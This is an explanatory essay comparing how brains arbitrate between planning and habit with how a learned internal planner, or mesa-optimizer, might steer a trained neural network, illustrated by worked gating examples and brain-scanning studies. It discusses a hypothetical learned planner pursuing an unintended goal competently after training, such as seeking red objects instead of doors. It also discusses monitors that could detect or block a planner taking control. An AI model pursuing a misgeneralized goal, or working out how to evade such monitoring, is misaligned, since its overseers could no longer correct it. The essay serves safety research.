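# Control arbitration in brains and in end-to-end trained networks: where the comparison fails

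## The argument from brains and what it assumes about networks

Control arbitration is the process that determines how much each of several ways of choosing influences an action. Neuroscientists mostly study arbitration between planning and habit. A person or a rat can plan ahead, or can act from habit by repeating what has been rewarded before, and something in the brain has to determine which of these guides the next movement. Some writers on AI safety apply this picture to artificial neural networks and argue roughly as follows.

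1. Animals, people included, act mostly from habit.
2. At some moments, typically when a situation is new or a lot depends on it, planning takes over.
3. Those moments are few, but they settle much of where the animal ends up.
4. A trained network may also consist mostly of heuristics, meaning learned rules that map situations to outputs without evaluating consequences, with a planner somewhere among them.
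5. That planner could therefore steer the network, in the sense of determining where its behaviour ends up, even if heuristics produce most of its single outputs.

The steps of the argument come from different sources. Beren Millidge (2022), in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, supplies the first two and raises the fourth. Millidge calls planning direct optimization because the system works out an answer on the spot. He calls habit amortized optimization because the computation spent on learning is spread over many later uses, each of which needs little more. He argues that people rely almost entirely on amortized responses when a task is familiar, when they are not concentrating or when they are doing several things at once, and that they plan when a task is new and hard and they have the energy for it. Millidge then asks whether a network trained to give amortized answers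 might come to contain a direct optimizer, and thinks the architectures of the time made a powerful one hard to build.

The third step has less evidence to support it. Laboratory experiments measure which process controls a lever press or a choice between two options. Any estimate of how much of an animal's life depends on its planned actions is an extrapolation from those results.

### Planning and habit

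In *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*, Drummond and Niv distinguish two kinds of control. Planning, or model-based control, means choosing actions by predicting their consequences and comparing the predicted outcomes. Habit, or model-free control, means choosing actions by stored values learned from past rewards, without predicting consequences. In their example, a commuter who has just moved house can plan a new route home from work, but may turn towards the old address out of habit while talking to a friend.

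Both descriptions come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from reward. A planner holds a model of the world: which situations exist, how likely each action is to lead from one to another, and what reward each offers. It simulates several courses of action in that model and picks the best. If the radio reports a blocked road, the planner changes one entry in the model and works out a new route. A habit system stores only one number for each action in each situation, an estimate of all the reward to come. After every action it computes a prediction error:

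prediction error = reward received + value of the new situation − stored value of the action

It then moves the stored value slightly in the direction of the error. Suppose the turn towards the old house has a stored value of 10 and the system corrects a tenth of each error. Hearing about the move does not change this value, because it produces no prediction error for the turn. Driving to the old house and finding nothing there produces an error of −10 and lowers the value to 9, so the driver may well make the same mistake again.

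Habitual and goal-directed behaviour do not match the two algorithms perfectly. In *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, Miller, Ludvig and colleagues accept that the two behaviours depend on cleanly separable circuits, but argue that the usual mapping needs revision.

Experiments on rats show when habit or planning controls behavior. After moderate training on a lever, rats press it less once experimenters have made the food unappealing, but after extensive training they keep pressing. Control can also switch between habit and planning from one action to the next. Bernard Balleine and colleagues trained hungry rats to press a lever and then pull a chain for food, and tested them when they were full. The rats kept pressing the lever but pulled the chain far less, as if habit controlled the first action and planning the second.

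Nathaniel Daw and colleagues proposed an explanation based on confidence. A planner's estimate gets worse with each further step it has to simulate, and a habit's estimate gets better with each repetition, so the brain should rely on the more certain estimate, or average the two with more weight on the more precise one. In Balleine's experiment, the lever press is further from the food than the chain pull, so it is harder to plan. The resources each system needs may also matter. Farrell and Toyoizumi (2026), in *Cortex and subcortex play distinct roles over learning*, model a planner with limited memory that learns alongside a habit system that needs fewer resources, and note that there are still few satisfying theories of this division of labour.

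### Mesa-optimizers

On the AI side of the argument, a planner that nobody designed is called a mesa-optimizer, from the Greek for "below". The term comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective represented inside the system. The definition is about internal structure, not behaviour. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer because it runs no search. The procedure that trains a network searches through possible settings of the network, and when the trained network also runs a search, it is a mesa-optimizer.

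They worry that the two searches can have different objectives. For example, a maze-solving system might be rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. It might learn to seek doors or to seek red things, and its training reward would be the same either way. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, a system that had learned to seek red things would navigate competently to the wrong place.

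Hubinger and colleagues warn that "mesa-optimizer" refers to the whole network, not to a subsystem or "subagent" inside it. Later writers use the term more loosely; Millidge, for example, writes of mesa-optimizers inside the network. The steering argument depends on this looser sense because the planner it describes is one part of a system made mostly of heuristics.

Would training produce such a thing? Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model. Suppose the world contains N kinds of situation, each of which calls for a different policy. Training has P bits of optimization to spend, where one bit halves the set of remaining candidates. To build a network that can itself apply x bits of search in each situation costs f(x) of that budget, and training has to spread the remainder over all N situations. Each situation then receives

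(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits in total. To put illustrative numbers on it, say that every bit of search the network can do costs 50 bits of training. One more bit of search then adds 1 to the total and takes away 50/N, so search pays when there are more than 50 kinds of situation and heuristics do better when there are fewer. Tic-tac-toe falls on the heuristic side, since simple rules play it perfectly, while chess and Go, with their endless new positions, favour search. Hubinger and colleagues concede that the model rests on questionable simplifications. They also expect a penalty on running time to push the other way, because a heuristic computed in advance is quicker to use.

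Hubinger and colleagues compare evolution to training and the whole brain to the trained network, in what they call an "evocative analogy" that they do not expect to survive intense scrutiny. Plants carry out heuristics that evolution selected, while humans also search for ways to get what they want, which may not be what spreads their genes. The steering argument needs a comparison with how planning and habit share control within one brain, which this analogy does not address.

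### How a network is built and studied

An artificial neural network is a calculation arranged in layers of simple units. Its weights are numbers that determine how strongly one unit affects the next. Training sets the weights, and they stay fixed in ordinary use. Its activations are the values the units take while the network processes an input, so they change with every input. In end-to-end training, an algorithm called gradient descent calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the score on a single objective. It then adjusts all the weights together, without an engineer assigning one region to planning and another to habit.

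Most language models are transformers. For each token (a word or fragment of a word), a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. Every layer reads this list and adds its output to those numbers. Attention heads bring in information from other positions in the text, and feed-forward (MLP) layers compute on each position separately. Because every layer adds to the same stream, two strategies can compete through addition alone, without a separate weight that turns one up and the other down.

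Researchers often use two tools, probes and ablation, to study what happens inside a network. A probe is a small model trained on the network's activations to test whether they contain some piece of information, such as the move a game-playing network will make two turns later. A successful probe doesn't show whether the network uses that information. Ablation, the counterpart of a lesion in a brain, goes further. Researchers remove part of the network, or set that part's activations to zero, and measure what the network can no longer do.

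### Where the comparison might fail

Brains may contain circuits that evolved for arbitration. In a network, gradient descent would have to produce an arbiter, a distinct part that weighs one strategy against another, as a by-product of lowering the training loss. *Willpower, Human and Machine*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that arbitration is unavoidable once a planner is added on top of older instincts, because the whole system needs a policy for when to use which. But such a policy does not require a separate part. The brain's arbiter is also less well established than the steering argument suggests, since Drummond and Niv write that researchers do not yet know where arbitration takes place.

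The tissue, or substrate, is another candidate. Drummond and Niv describe two largely parallel loops from the cortex through the striatum and thalamus and back, one for habit and one for planning. If experimenters damage either loop, control reverts to the other. In a network trained end to end, the same heads and units could serve both planning and heuristics, and there is no obvious reason why gradient descent would keep them apart. The contrast is one of degree, though, because the brain's loops are interconnected, and planning can use the habit system's stored values to judge positions when there is no time to simulate further.

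Brains also have neuromodulators, chemicals released over many neurons at once that change how those neurons respond or learn. Dopamine carries prediction errors to the habit loop. Noradrenaline seems to signal that the environment has changed, which should shift control from habit towards planning. A network has no such chemicals, and its training usually combines everything into one score. Even a fruit fly has more varied learning signals. An essay in Asterisk counts about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron in the fly brain, each feeding its own compartments of a learning centre. A network might still learn a pattern of activations that acts on many parts at once, as noradrenaline does, but it would take experiments to find out whether any network has done so.

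### Five conclusions about networks

If the comparison holds in spite of these differences, five conclusions about networks follow from it.

1. *A planner behind few actions can still determine outcomes.* A driver who plans the route and handles every gear change from habit still arrives at the planned address. For a network, the thing to measure is whether the planner's removal changes where behaviour ends up (a puzzle solved, a game lost), and a count of the moves it chose would miss this.

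2. *Control passes to the planner in novel or high-stakes situations.* Novelty has the better support. Hubinger and colleagues give search its advantage there too, since heuristics must hold across every situation while search can fit an answer to the one at hand. High stakes are doubtful even in people. Drummond and Niv report work by Ross Otto and colleagues in which stress reduced planning, and so did a second task that occupied working memory. An important decision made under pressure may therefore fall to habit.

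3. *The handover has a location or a signal that an observer could watch or disable.* Of the five, this has the most direct practical use: a monitor could raise an alarm when a planner gains control of a network, or an engineer could block the switch. It requires an arbiter, or at least some readable trace of arbitration.

4. *Long training moves control from planner to heuristics.* The overtrained rats suggest this, but *Willpower, Human and Machine* predicts the reverse for AI. Gradient descent finds reflexes first, the planner starts out worse than they are at most things, and only with enough further training does the system learn to favour it. The two predictions begin from different places. A rat comes to the lever with a working planner, whereas a network at the start of training has none.

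5. *Planner and heuristics can be removed separately.* Lesion studies established something close to this for brains. In a network it would mean that one ablation abolishes planning and leaves the heuristics intact, and that a different ablation does the opposite.

### Mesa-optimizer, steered optimizer or neither

Hubinger and colleagues would accept only some of this. In 2019 they thought that most machine learning favoured networks of highly tuned heuristics, because developers spent far more computation on training a model than on running it. They expected mesa-optimizers mostly in later systems. *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans* has since described a network trained by reinforcement learning as a "concrete example of a mesa-optimizer".

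Steve Byrnes, a physicist who turned to AI safety, doubts that the word fits the brain at all, at least below the level of evolution. His *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, last revised in January 2026, divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem makes up over 90 per cent of the brain, including the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, and starts out with no useful knowledge. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, consists of mostly hardwired circuits that issue rewards and other training signals. In Byrnes's scheme, these circuits steer the planner by shaping what it learns to pursue, whereas in the argument from brains, the planner steers behaviour.

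Byrnes drew the contrast in a discussion under *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*, a post that presents the prefrontal cortex as a mesa-optimizer trained by the dopamine system. Byrnes preferred the term "steered optimizer" because reward keeps correcting the cortex while it acts, whereas a mesa-optimizer's training can end before deployment. Byrnes's second reason was doubt that a competitive planner would emerge without being programmed. The Go program AlphaGo, for example, searches through moves because its engineers wrote the search.

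Byrnes conceded that outside reward bears on a tiny fraction of thoughts, and gave the example of a hermit who spends years polishing clever phrases for a book with nobody to approve of them. A brain's planner can thus run for long stretches on goals it has learned, which makes it more like a network with fixed weights than the term "continuous correction" suggests. The difference still matters for the steering argument. If an animal's planner goes astray, the animal will sooner or later experience pain, hunger or disapproval, and its learning will adjust. The same mistake causes no such adjustment in a network whose weights no longer change. Evidence that planning usually serves an animal well is therefore weak evidence about what a learned planner would do after training stops.

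The AI researcher Rohin Shah raised another objection in that discussion. The post relied on a network that adapted to new tasks after its weights were fixed. Shah replied that any good policy for such tasks has to use what it has observed, so the behaviour alone was roughly "zero evidence" that the weights encoded a search. His objection follows from Hubinger and colleagues' definition, and it applies equally to anyone who infers a planner from clever behaviour.

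*Clarifying mesa-optimization*, a post from a 2022 training programme for alignment researchers, rejects the idea that a network contains a distinct planner among its heuristics. It compares a network to a chess grandmaster with one second to move, who has no time to search but has intuitions shaped by years of searching. The post predicts that networks contain a messy stack of such heuristics, which only approximate optimization. Its main argument is that tree search repeats one operation many times, while a transformer has a fixed number of layers and would need a new copy of the operation in each, taking up space that heuristics could use better. The post also notes that AlphaGo Zero, a later version of the Go program, still plays strongly with its tree search switched off, at an Elo rating of 3,055.

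The post predicts that a network trained on the knapsack problem (choosing the most valuable items that fit a weight limit) should not rediscover the textbook algorithms. It also predicts that a general language model should use different circuits for chess and Go, although one search procedure could serve both. A commenter disagreed, citing 2022 work by Garg and colleagues in which a 12-layer transformer learned from the examples in its input about as well as 5,000 steps of gradient descent would. The commenter thought that averaging over similar examples could not explain this result. A co-author of the post thought the evidence for internal gradient descent was inconclusive, but said that finding a textbook algorithm in a knapsack network would change their view considerably.

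If the post is right, the network has no separate planner, so the first conclusions to fail are that we could watch control pass to a planner and that we could remove the planner separately. A small amount of planning could still control outcomes, but planning would be something the network does to varying degrees in many layers at once. The argument from depth, however, covers only a single forward pass, the one trip through the layers that produces one token. A model that writes out its reasoning gets another pass with every token and can return to its earlier steps, and the post acknowledges that this permits fairly complicated reasoning.

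## Gated and summed control: a worked comparison

A system with both a planner and heuristics has to combine their preferences. It can add them (summed control), or an arbiter can first scale each one up or down (gated control). A small example with made-up numbers shows how much the difference matters.

A driver reaches a junction with two possible turns, A and B. The planner favours A and a heuristic favours B. Each preference has a margin in log-odds, which is the natural logarithm of how many times more likely the preferred turn is than the other. The planner's margin is 2, which makes A about 7 times more likely than B, so a driver who followed the planner alone would take A 88 per cent of the time. The heuristic's margin, h, varies with the situation.

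### Adding the preferences

Under summed control, the probability of taking A is

P(A) = s(2 − h), where s(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

The function s turns log-odds back into a probability. Consider three situations.

- *Familiar.* On the daily commute the heuristic has a margin of 6. P(A) is about 0.02, and the driver takes the usual turn.
- *Novel, with a weak heuristic.* In a strange town the driver has only a faint habit of bearing one way, so h is 0.5 and P(A) is about 0.82.
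- *Novel, with a heuristic that stays confident.* The driver has just moved house, but the turn towards the old address keeps its full margin of 6. P(A) is about 0.02 again, and the driver heads for the wrong house.

In the strange town, the planner's modest margin is enough to decide the action because the heuristic contributes little. The system doesn't detect that the situation is new, even though control seems to pass to the planner for that reason. Summed control can therefore produce the handover that the steering argument predicts, but only where novelty happens to weaken the heuristics. Otherwise, a strong heuristic outweighs the planner even when the heuristic is wrong, as sometimes happens in a chess network that looks ahead.

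In a transformer, the sum can form in the residual stream. Even attention heads in the same layer add to it independently, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues showed in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). The network computes its score for each possible next token from that stream, and the difference between two tokens' scores is their log-odds. Transformers also rescale the stream before reading it, but this affects every contribution alike, so it can't strengthen the planner relative to a heuristic.

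Adding log-odds amounts to multiplying probabilities and rescaling them to sum to one. Hinton (2002), in *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*, calls a model that does this a product of experts and points out that it can be much sharper than any of its members. If the planner favours A by 2 in log-odds and a heuristic favours A by 1, the sum is 3 and P(A) is 0.95, higher than either gives alone. The drawback is that one member can nearly veto an option by giving it almost no probability, as the old commute does to the turn for the new house.

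### Adding a gate

An arbiter gives the planner a weight w between 0 and 1 and gives the heuristic the rest:

P(A) = s(2w − h(1 − w))

Suppose the arbiter sets w by comparing how reliable the two have been, on a scale from 0 to 1:

w = s(8 × (planner's reliability − heuristic's reliability))

The 8 determines how sharply the weight responds to a difference in reliability. Suppose that for the driver who has moved house, the planner's reliability is 0.8 and the heuristic's is 0.3. Then w is about 0.98, the total margin 2w − 6(1 − w) is about 1.86, and P(A) is about 0.86. The planner's choice therefore prevails under gating, though not under summing. If the heuristic's reliability is 0.9 on the familiar commute, the habitual choice prevails under the same gate.

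| Situation | Heuristic's margin for B | P(A), summed | Heuristic's reliability | Planner's weight w | P(A), gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 6 | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Novel, weak heuristic | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.3 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Novel, confident heuristic | 6 | 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.98 | 0.86 |

To overcome a margin of 6, the planner needs a weight above 0.75, which requires its reliability to exceed the heuristic's by about 0.14. If the arbiter estimated the heuristic's reliability at 0.7, the heuristic would still win. An arbiter that used confidence as its measure of reliability would do no better than summing.

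The figure of 0.3 could come from recent prediction errors. *Why and how the brain weights contributions from a mixture of experts* proposes that the brain allocates control according to the relative reliability of each system's predictions. *Value signals guide abstraction during learning* gives a formula for such a gate, weighting several learners by their recent squared errors. With two learners, the formula reduces to the function s applied to the difference between their errors.

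However, a gate that learns from errors adjusts only after mistakes have been made. Suppose the old turn starts with a reliability of 0.9 and loses a fifth of its current reliability each time it leads to the wrong house. P(A) is 0.03 on the first evening, 0.32 after one mistake and 0.70 after two. The reliability falls to about 0.3 only after five mistakes. This gate would not help at a junction the driver passes only once. To work the first time, an arbiter needs some other cue, such as a signal that the surroundings are unfamiliar.

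Reliability also can't explain why people plan more when more money is at stake, since a bigger prize doesn't make either system's predictions more accurate. In *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Kool, Cushman and Gershman report an experiment that multiplied the rewards on some trials by five. People planned more on those trials in a version of the task where planning earned more than habit, but not in a version where it earned no more. Kool and colleagues conclude that the brain weighs what each system earns against the effort of planning. The result suggests that people plan more at high stakes than the experiments on stress would lead us to expect, at least when the stakes come without pressure.

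Such an arbiter must take little effort to run. If it had to calculate in detail the benefit of planning, it would use up the effort it is supposed to save. Kool and colleagues therefore suggest that the arbiter works like a habit and stores a learned value for each system.

### When a weight is a gate

The evidence for a weight in people comes largely from a two-step task. In one version, a player picks one of two spaceships, each of which usually flies to its own planet, and then picks an alien there that may give a reward. If a ship makes a rare trip to the other planet and the player is rewarded there, habit favours choosing the same ship again, while planning favours the other ship, which usually goes to that planet. Players do some of each, and researchers estimate w by finding the mixture that best fits their choices.

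A good fit does not show that there is an arbiter. If w never changes, the gated formula is a sum with rescaled parts. With w fixed at 0.5, the total margin is (2 − h)/2, and the planner wins in exactly the same situations as under summed control. More generally, a gate that ignores its input leaves an ordinary mixture with fixed proportions (lecture notes, *Mixtures and Products of Experts*). One of the models in *Deliberation and Procedural Automation on a Two-Step Task for Rats* has a constant weight of this kind. Economides, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2015), in *Model-Based Reasoning in Humans Becomes Automatic with Training*, let the weight drift from day to day, which can capture the effect of practice but not a switch in control between one choice and the next.

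Brains may also sum the contributions of different control systems. Balleine and Dezfouli (2019), in *Hierarchical Action Control*, propose that a habit partly activates a movement and calls up the movement's expected outcome. An evaluation of that outcome then adds to the activation or blocks the movement. They write that it is unknown whether an arbitrator regulates how much each system contributes.

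### Gates in trained networks

Networks can certainly have gates, because engineers build them. Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan and two colleagues introduced the best-known design, the mixture of experts, in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (1991). It has several sub-networks, called experts, and a gating network that gives each expert a weight. The weights sum to one, so with two experts the output is

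y = g₁y₁ + g₂y₂

where y₁ and y₂ are the experts' outputs and g₁ and g₂ are their weights.

Jacobs and Jordan, in *A competitive modular connectionist architecture*, used gradient methods to train a gate and three experts together on two vision problems, identifying which of nine objects was in view and which of nine places it was in. They did not assign the experts to problems. After training, the simplest expert always handled the "where" problem, for which it was sufficient, and a larger one handled the "what" problem. So end-to-end training can produce a working gate and a division of labour, although here the designers had supplied the gating network.

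Many large language models now use this design. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (Li, 2026) reports that Kimi K2 sends each token to eight of its 384 experts, and GPT-OSS-120B sends each token to four of its 128. The experts are feed-forward blocks, and the router need not be choosing between planning and heuristics when it selects among them. The layer then adds the experts' weighted output to the residual stream, so these models both gate and sum.

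A transformer without a router can also learn to gate, because some of its parts multiply one computed value by another. In an attention head, one calculation determines how much to take from each earlier token, another determines what to take, and the head multiplies the two. The head could therefore pass on a strategy's result in one context and almost none of it in another. *Learning Multiplicative Interactions* (Hinton, 2013) distinguishes this kind of multiplication, in which one variable scales another's effect, from the multiplication of probabilities in a product of experts.

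Addition alone can suppress a heuristic as a gate would. Suppose some units respond to unfamiliar input by adding 5.5 in favour of A. The driver who has moved house then has a total margin of 2 − 6 + 5.5 = 1.5, and P(A) rises from 0.02 to 0.82, as if the heuristic had been weak. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some units and heads in transformers delete what they read by writing its negative, perhaps only under certain conditions. They interpreted this as clearing space in the stream and did not link it to competing strategies.

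Gated and summed control thus differ in degree. A router's weights are easy to read for anyone monitoring the handover, while suppression spread over hundreds of units could have the same effect and be hard to locate. Gradient descent is also unlikely to produce a suppressor unless the training data include cases in which a confident heuristic was wrong. Even then, the suppressor would have to generalise to new cases of the same kind.

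### Share of actions and influence on outcomes

The number of actions a planner chooses doesn't determine how much it affects where behaviour ends up. Dezfouli and Balleine (2013), in *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*, give the example of someone choosing between a restaurant on the near side of a road and one on the far side. The planner chooses the far one and starts a road-crossing habit: walk to the crossing, look left, cross. Control returns to the planner when the habit ends. In this scheme, the planner selects each habit as a whole sequence, and no arbiter settles the individual steps.

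Dezfouli and Balleine tested the idea that habits are action sequences on 15 people, using a two-step task with slot machines. If the idea is right, a player who repeats a rewarded first key press should tend to repeat the second one too, even when a different machine has appeared. Players did this, but a simulated system with an arbiter at every step did not. Dezfouli and Balleine conclude that stored values are not needed to explain the habits in this task, though they do not rule out every account that uses them.

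The same arrangement can give a planner a lot of influence over a long run of behaviour. For example, four steps in a 200-step run might be branch points with two options each. If the branches never rejoin, there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible end states. A planner that decides only the four branch points chooses 2 per cent of the steps but selects among all 16 end states, while heuristics handle the other 196 steps.

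Suppose that at each branch point there is an independent 50% chance that the heuristics alone would make the same choice as the planner. Removing the planner then reverses only two of the 200 choices on average, but it changes the end state in 15 out of 16 runs.

For this to work, the planner has to prevail at the branch points. With a gate, it prevails at each one with probability 0.86 even when a confident heuristic opposes it at all four, so it reaches its chosen end state in slightly more than half of runs. Under summed control, a confident heuristic at just one branch point reduces this to about 1 per cent of runs, even if the planner prevails at each of the other three with probability 0.82. The planner gets another chance where a wrong turn can be undone, so its prospects are worst when the important choices are irreversible.

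The planner's preferences also have to be consistent across branch points. Tossing a coin at each of the four points would select one of the same 16 end states, but without aiming at any of them. A planner that aims at one end state for the first two choices and another for the last two may reach neither.

Even a consistent planner may get its goals from habit. Kool and colleagues describe a journalist who starts each day with familiar goals, such as getting interviews and writing a draft, because these have worked before. The journalist then plans how to reach that day's interviewee. Experiments by Cushman and Adam Morris support this arrangement. A reward changed which goal people pursued next, even when they had to use a different action to reach it. If a network worked the same way, its planner could make the choice at every branch point while a heuristic determined which of the 16 end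 states to aim for.

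## A human prefrontal signal that weighs planning against habit

The best evidence for a dedicated arbiter comes from brain-scanning experiments in which people make quick choices for small sums of money. Activity in a patch of cortex low on the side of the frontal lobe tracks how well the planning system and the habit system have each been predicting events. An arbiter that compares the two systems' reliability would need this information.

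### Control by the more certain system

The confidence-based account described earlier came before the brain scans. Daw, Niv and Dayan set it out in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005). In this account, the brain takes each action's value from whichever system estimates it with more certainty, and is more likely to choose an action with a higher value. In the driver example, this would be a gate whose weight w is always 0 or 1 and can differ between the two turns.

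The two systems are uncertain for different reasons. The planner uses experience efficiently, because one new fact about the task immediately changes the value of every action that leads to the affected outcome. But a long search requires shortcuts, so Daw, Niv and Dayan add some noise to the planner's estimate for every step it searches. The habit system looks up stored values, which adds no such noise, but when a reward changes, only the value of the last action before it changes at first. The values of earlier actions change only with further experience.

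Daw, Niv and Dayan simulated a rat that presses a lever and then collects food from a magazine. Early in training, the planner's value estimates were more certain than the habit system's for both actions. After long training, the habit system's estimate became more certain for the lever press, which takes an extra step of search to evaluate, but the planner's remained more certain for the magazine. The theory also explains an exception to the usual effect of overtraining: rats trained for a long time with two actions and two foods still cut back on the action that earns a food they no longer want. This happens because each action gets less practice, and sparse experience reduces the certainty of the habit system's estimates more than the planner's.

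All this concerns when each system ought to be in control. The theory does not identify any tissue that makes the comparison.

### The two-step task

Making a food unappealing tests a rat's habits only once. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, devised a task that repeats a similar test on every trial. It has become a standard task for both people and recurrent neural networks. The spaceship game described earlier is a later version. In the original, 17 people each made about 200 pairs of choices, with two Tibetan characters instead of spaceships and two coloured screens instead of planets. Each character led to its usual screen 70 per cent of the time. The chances of a payout drifted slowly, so participants had to keep learning.

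Suppose a player lands on the unusual screen and wins, which raises that screen's value by 10 points. For a planner, the character the player just chose gains 3 points, because it leads there 30 per cent of the time, and the other gains 7, so the planner leans towards switching after a rare transition like this one. Habit appears in the data as a tendency to repeat any first choice that paid off, whether the transition was common or rare.

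As a group, the players used both planning and habit. The habit effect was positive in 14 of the 17 players and the planning effect in 10, with seven showing both. Daw, Gershman and colleagues fitted a mixture of the two strategies to the choices and found a median weight on planning of 39 per cent. They held each player's weight fixed, so the model's fit is not evidence of an arbiter.

The scans raised doubts about whether the two systems are separate. Standard accounts predicted that the ventral striatum, deep in the brain, would carry only the habit system's prediction errors. The signal there also reflected planning, in about the same proportion as each player's choices did. Daw, Gershman and colleagues took this as a challenge to the idea of a separate habit learner. If the two kinds of value are already mixed by that stage, it is less clear what an arbiter would choose between.

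### From prediction errors to a weight

In *Neural computations underlying arbitration between model-based and model-free learning* (2014), Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty replaced the fixed weight with one that changes from trial to trial. Their model works in four steps.

1. *Record each system's errors.* The planner stores the probability that each action in each situation leads to each possible next situation. Its state prediction error is 1 minus the probability it gave to the situation that followed. An outcome it expected with probability 0.9 produces an error of 0.1, and one it gave a probability of 0.1 produces an error of 0.9. The habit system computes the reward prediction error described earlier.

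2. *Convert the errors into reliabilities.* Recent errors that are few and small mean high reliability. *Neurocomputational model of compulsivity* (2024), which applies the model to obsessive-compulsive disorder, explains that the planner's reliability comes from Bayesian inference over its past errors. For habit, the model uses a simpler running estimate of how large the reward prediction errors have been, whatever their sign.

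3. *Update the weight.* P_MB is the probability of model-based control, and it changes over time according to

   dP_MB/dt = α(1 − P_MB) − βP_MB

   Here α is the rate at which control passes from habit to planning, and β is the rate at which it passes back.

4. *Combine the values.* The model weights the planner's value for each action by P_MB and the habit system's by 1 − P_MB, adds them, and turns the totals into choice probabilities.

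The rate α depends on how reliable habit has been:

α = A / (1 + e^(Bx))

where x is the habit system's reliability, A is the maximum rate and B determines how steeply the rate falls as x rises. The rate β falls in a similar way as the planner's reliability rises. These equations, which Kim, Park and colleagues set out in *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty in the arbitration* (2019), keep the arbiter cheap to run, because averaging past errors takes much less work than calculating the uncertainty of every value.

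With A = 1 and B = 4 for both rates, the driver from the earlier example has an α of about 0.027 and a β of about 0.039 on the familiar commute, where reliability is 0.8 for the planner and 0.9 for habit. The weight settles where the two flows balance, at α/(α + β), or about 0.40. If habit's reliability then drops to 0.3, α rises to 0.23 and the balance point to 0.86. With one update per trial, the weight climbs to 0.53 after one trial, 0.62 after two and 0.76 after five. This lag adds to the delay in detecting that habit has become unreliable, so the gate suits changes that last for a while.

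When nothing in the environment changes, the weight stays at its balance point and the model becomes the fixed mixture from the 2011 study, so only experiments that keep changing the conditions can provide evidence for a gate.

### Reliability signals in the frontal lobe

Lee and colleagues found signals for the two reliabilities, and for the comparison between them, in the inferior lateral prefrontal cortex (low on the side of the frontal lobe) and in the frontopolar cortex (at its front tip). They propose a one-sided gate, in which the arbiter suppresses habit when planning should take over and otherwise has no effect on it. This resembles the units in the earlier example that cancel part of a heuristic's margin.

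Kim and colleagues repeated the test with 24 adults, 22 of them in a scanner. Players made two choices in a row to win a silver, red or blue token, and the tokens' values changed on every trial (silver might be worth 6 cents, red 1 and blue 9). The second choice had two options in some blocks of trials and four in others. In some blocks, each choice led to its more likely result 90 per cent of the time, and in others its two possible results were equally likely. A planner with the correct probabilities has an average state prediction error of 0.18 in the 90 per cent blocks and 0.5 in the equal ones, so its reliability should fall when the results become equally likely.

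The inferior lateral prefrontal cortex on both sides of the brain tracked both reliabilities, and most strongly the larger of the two on each trial. An area in the middle of the frontal lobe carried the combined value that the gated formula produces.

The stronger response to the larger reliability does not quite fit the idea that the region is an arbiter. If one system's reliability is 0.8 and the other's is 0.3, the larger is 0.8 whether it belongs to the planner or the habit system. A region that tracked only the larger reliability could register that some system was predicting well, but it could not select that system. The separate responses to each reliability, and the comparison signal that Lee and colleagues reported, are better evidence for an arbiter.

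The players' choices do not establish a gate either. Kim and colleagues compared 117 versions of their model, all of them versions of a gate. They found that people relied more on habit when outcomes were unpredictable, but summed control might produce the same pattern. Suppose one second-stage situation is worth 8 and the other 2. If each first choice leads to its usual situation 90 per cent of the time, a planner values the two choices at 7.4 and 2.6. If each choice is equally likely to lead to either situation, both are worth 5. The planner then has no preference, so habit determines the choice without any change of weight. However, the blocks with equal odds lasted only five to seven trials, which gives a planner little time to learn the new odds, so summing may not explain the whole effect.

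The Lee model and the theory that inspired it also make different predictions for these blocks. Daw, Niv and Dayan define uncertainty as ignorance of an action's true value, and distinguish it from risk. Someone who knows that a coin is fair faces risk but knows the odds, and under their theory the brain would keep trusting a planner in that position. In the Lee model, every toss produces a large state prediction error, so the planner's reliability falls even if its model of the task is correct.

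In the best-fitting version of the model, the habit system stored a separate set of values for each token colour. A habit like this can respond to a new goal as soon as the goal appears, without predicting anything, so an experimenter could easily mistake it for planning. An experimenter could make the same mistake about a network's heuristics if they take the current goal as an input.

The scanner also limits what the study can show. It measured blood oxygen once every 2.8 seconds in cubes 3 millimetres across, each containing a great many neurons. A correlation with reliability shows only that the information is present, as with a successful probe in a network. The region might use the information to set the balance between planning and habit, or it might receive a copy after another region has set that balance. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how neurons use these signals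 to carry out arbitration.

### Advice, experience and other strategies

If the frontal signal belongs to an arbiter, that arbiter may weigh more than planning against habit. Diaconescu, Stecy and colleagues (2020), in *Neural arbitration between social and individual learning systems*, asked 48 volunteers to predict whether a blue or a green card would come up. Players could rely on the cards' recent record or on video advice from someone who knew more about the draw but sometimes had no reason to help. The experimenters varied the reliability of the two sources separately, so the advice was sometimes dependable while the cards were erratic, and sometimes the reverse. Players also bet between one and ten points on each prediction.

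The model that fitted best, out of nine, weighted the sources by precision, the inverse of uncertainty:

weight on advice = precision of advice / (precision of advice + precision of own experience)

It also allowed for some bias in each player for or against the adviser. As in the Lee model, more weight goes to the source that has been easier to predict.

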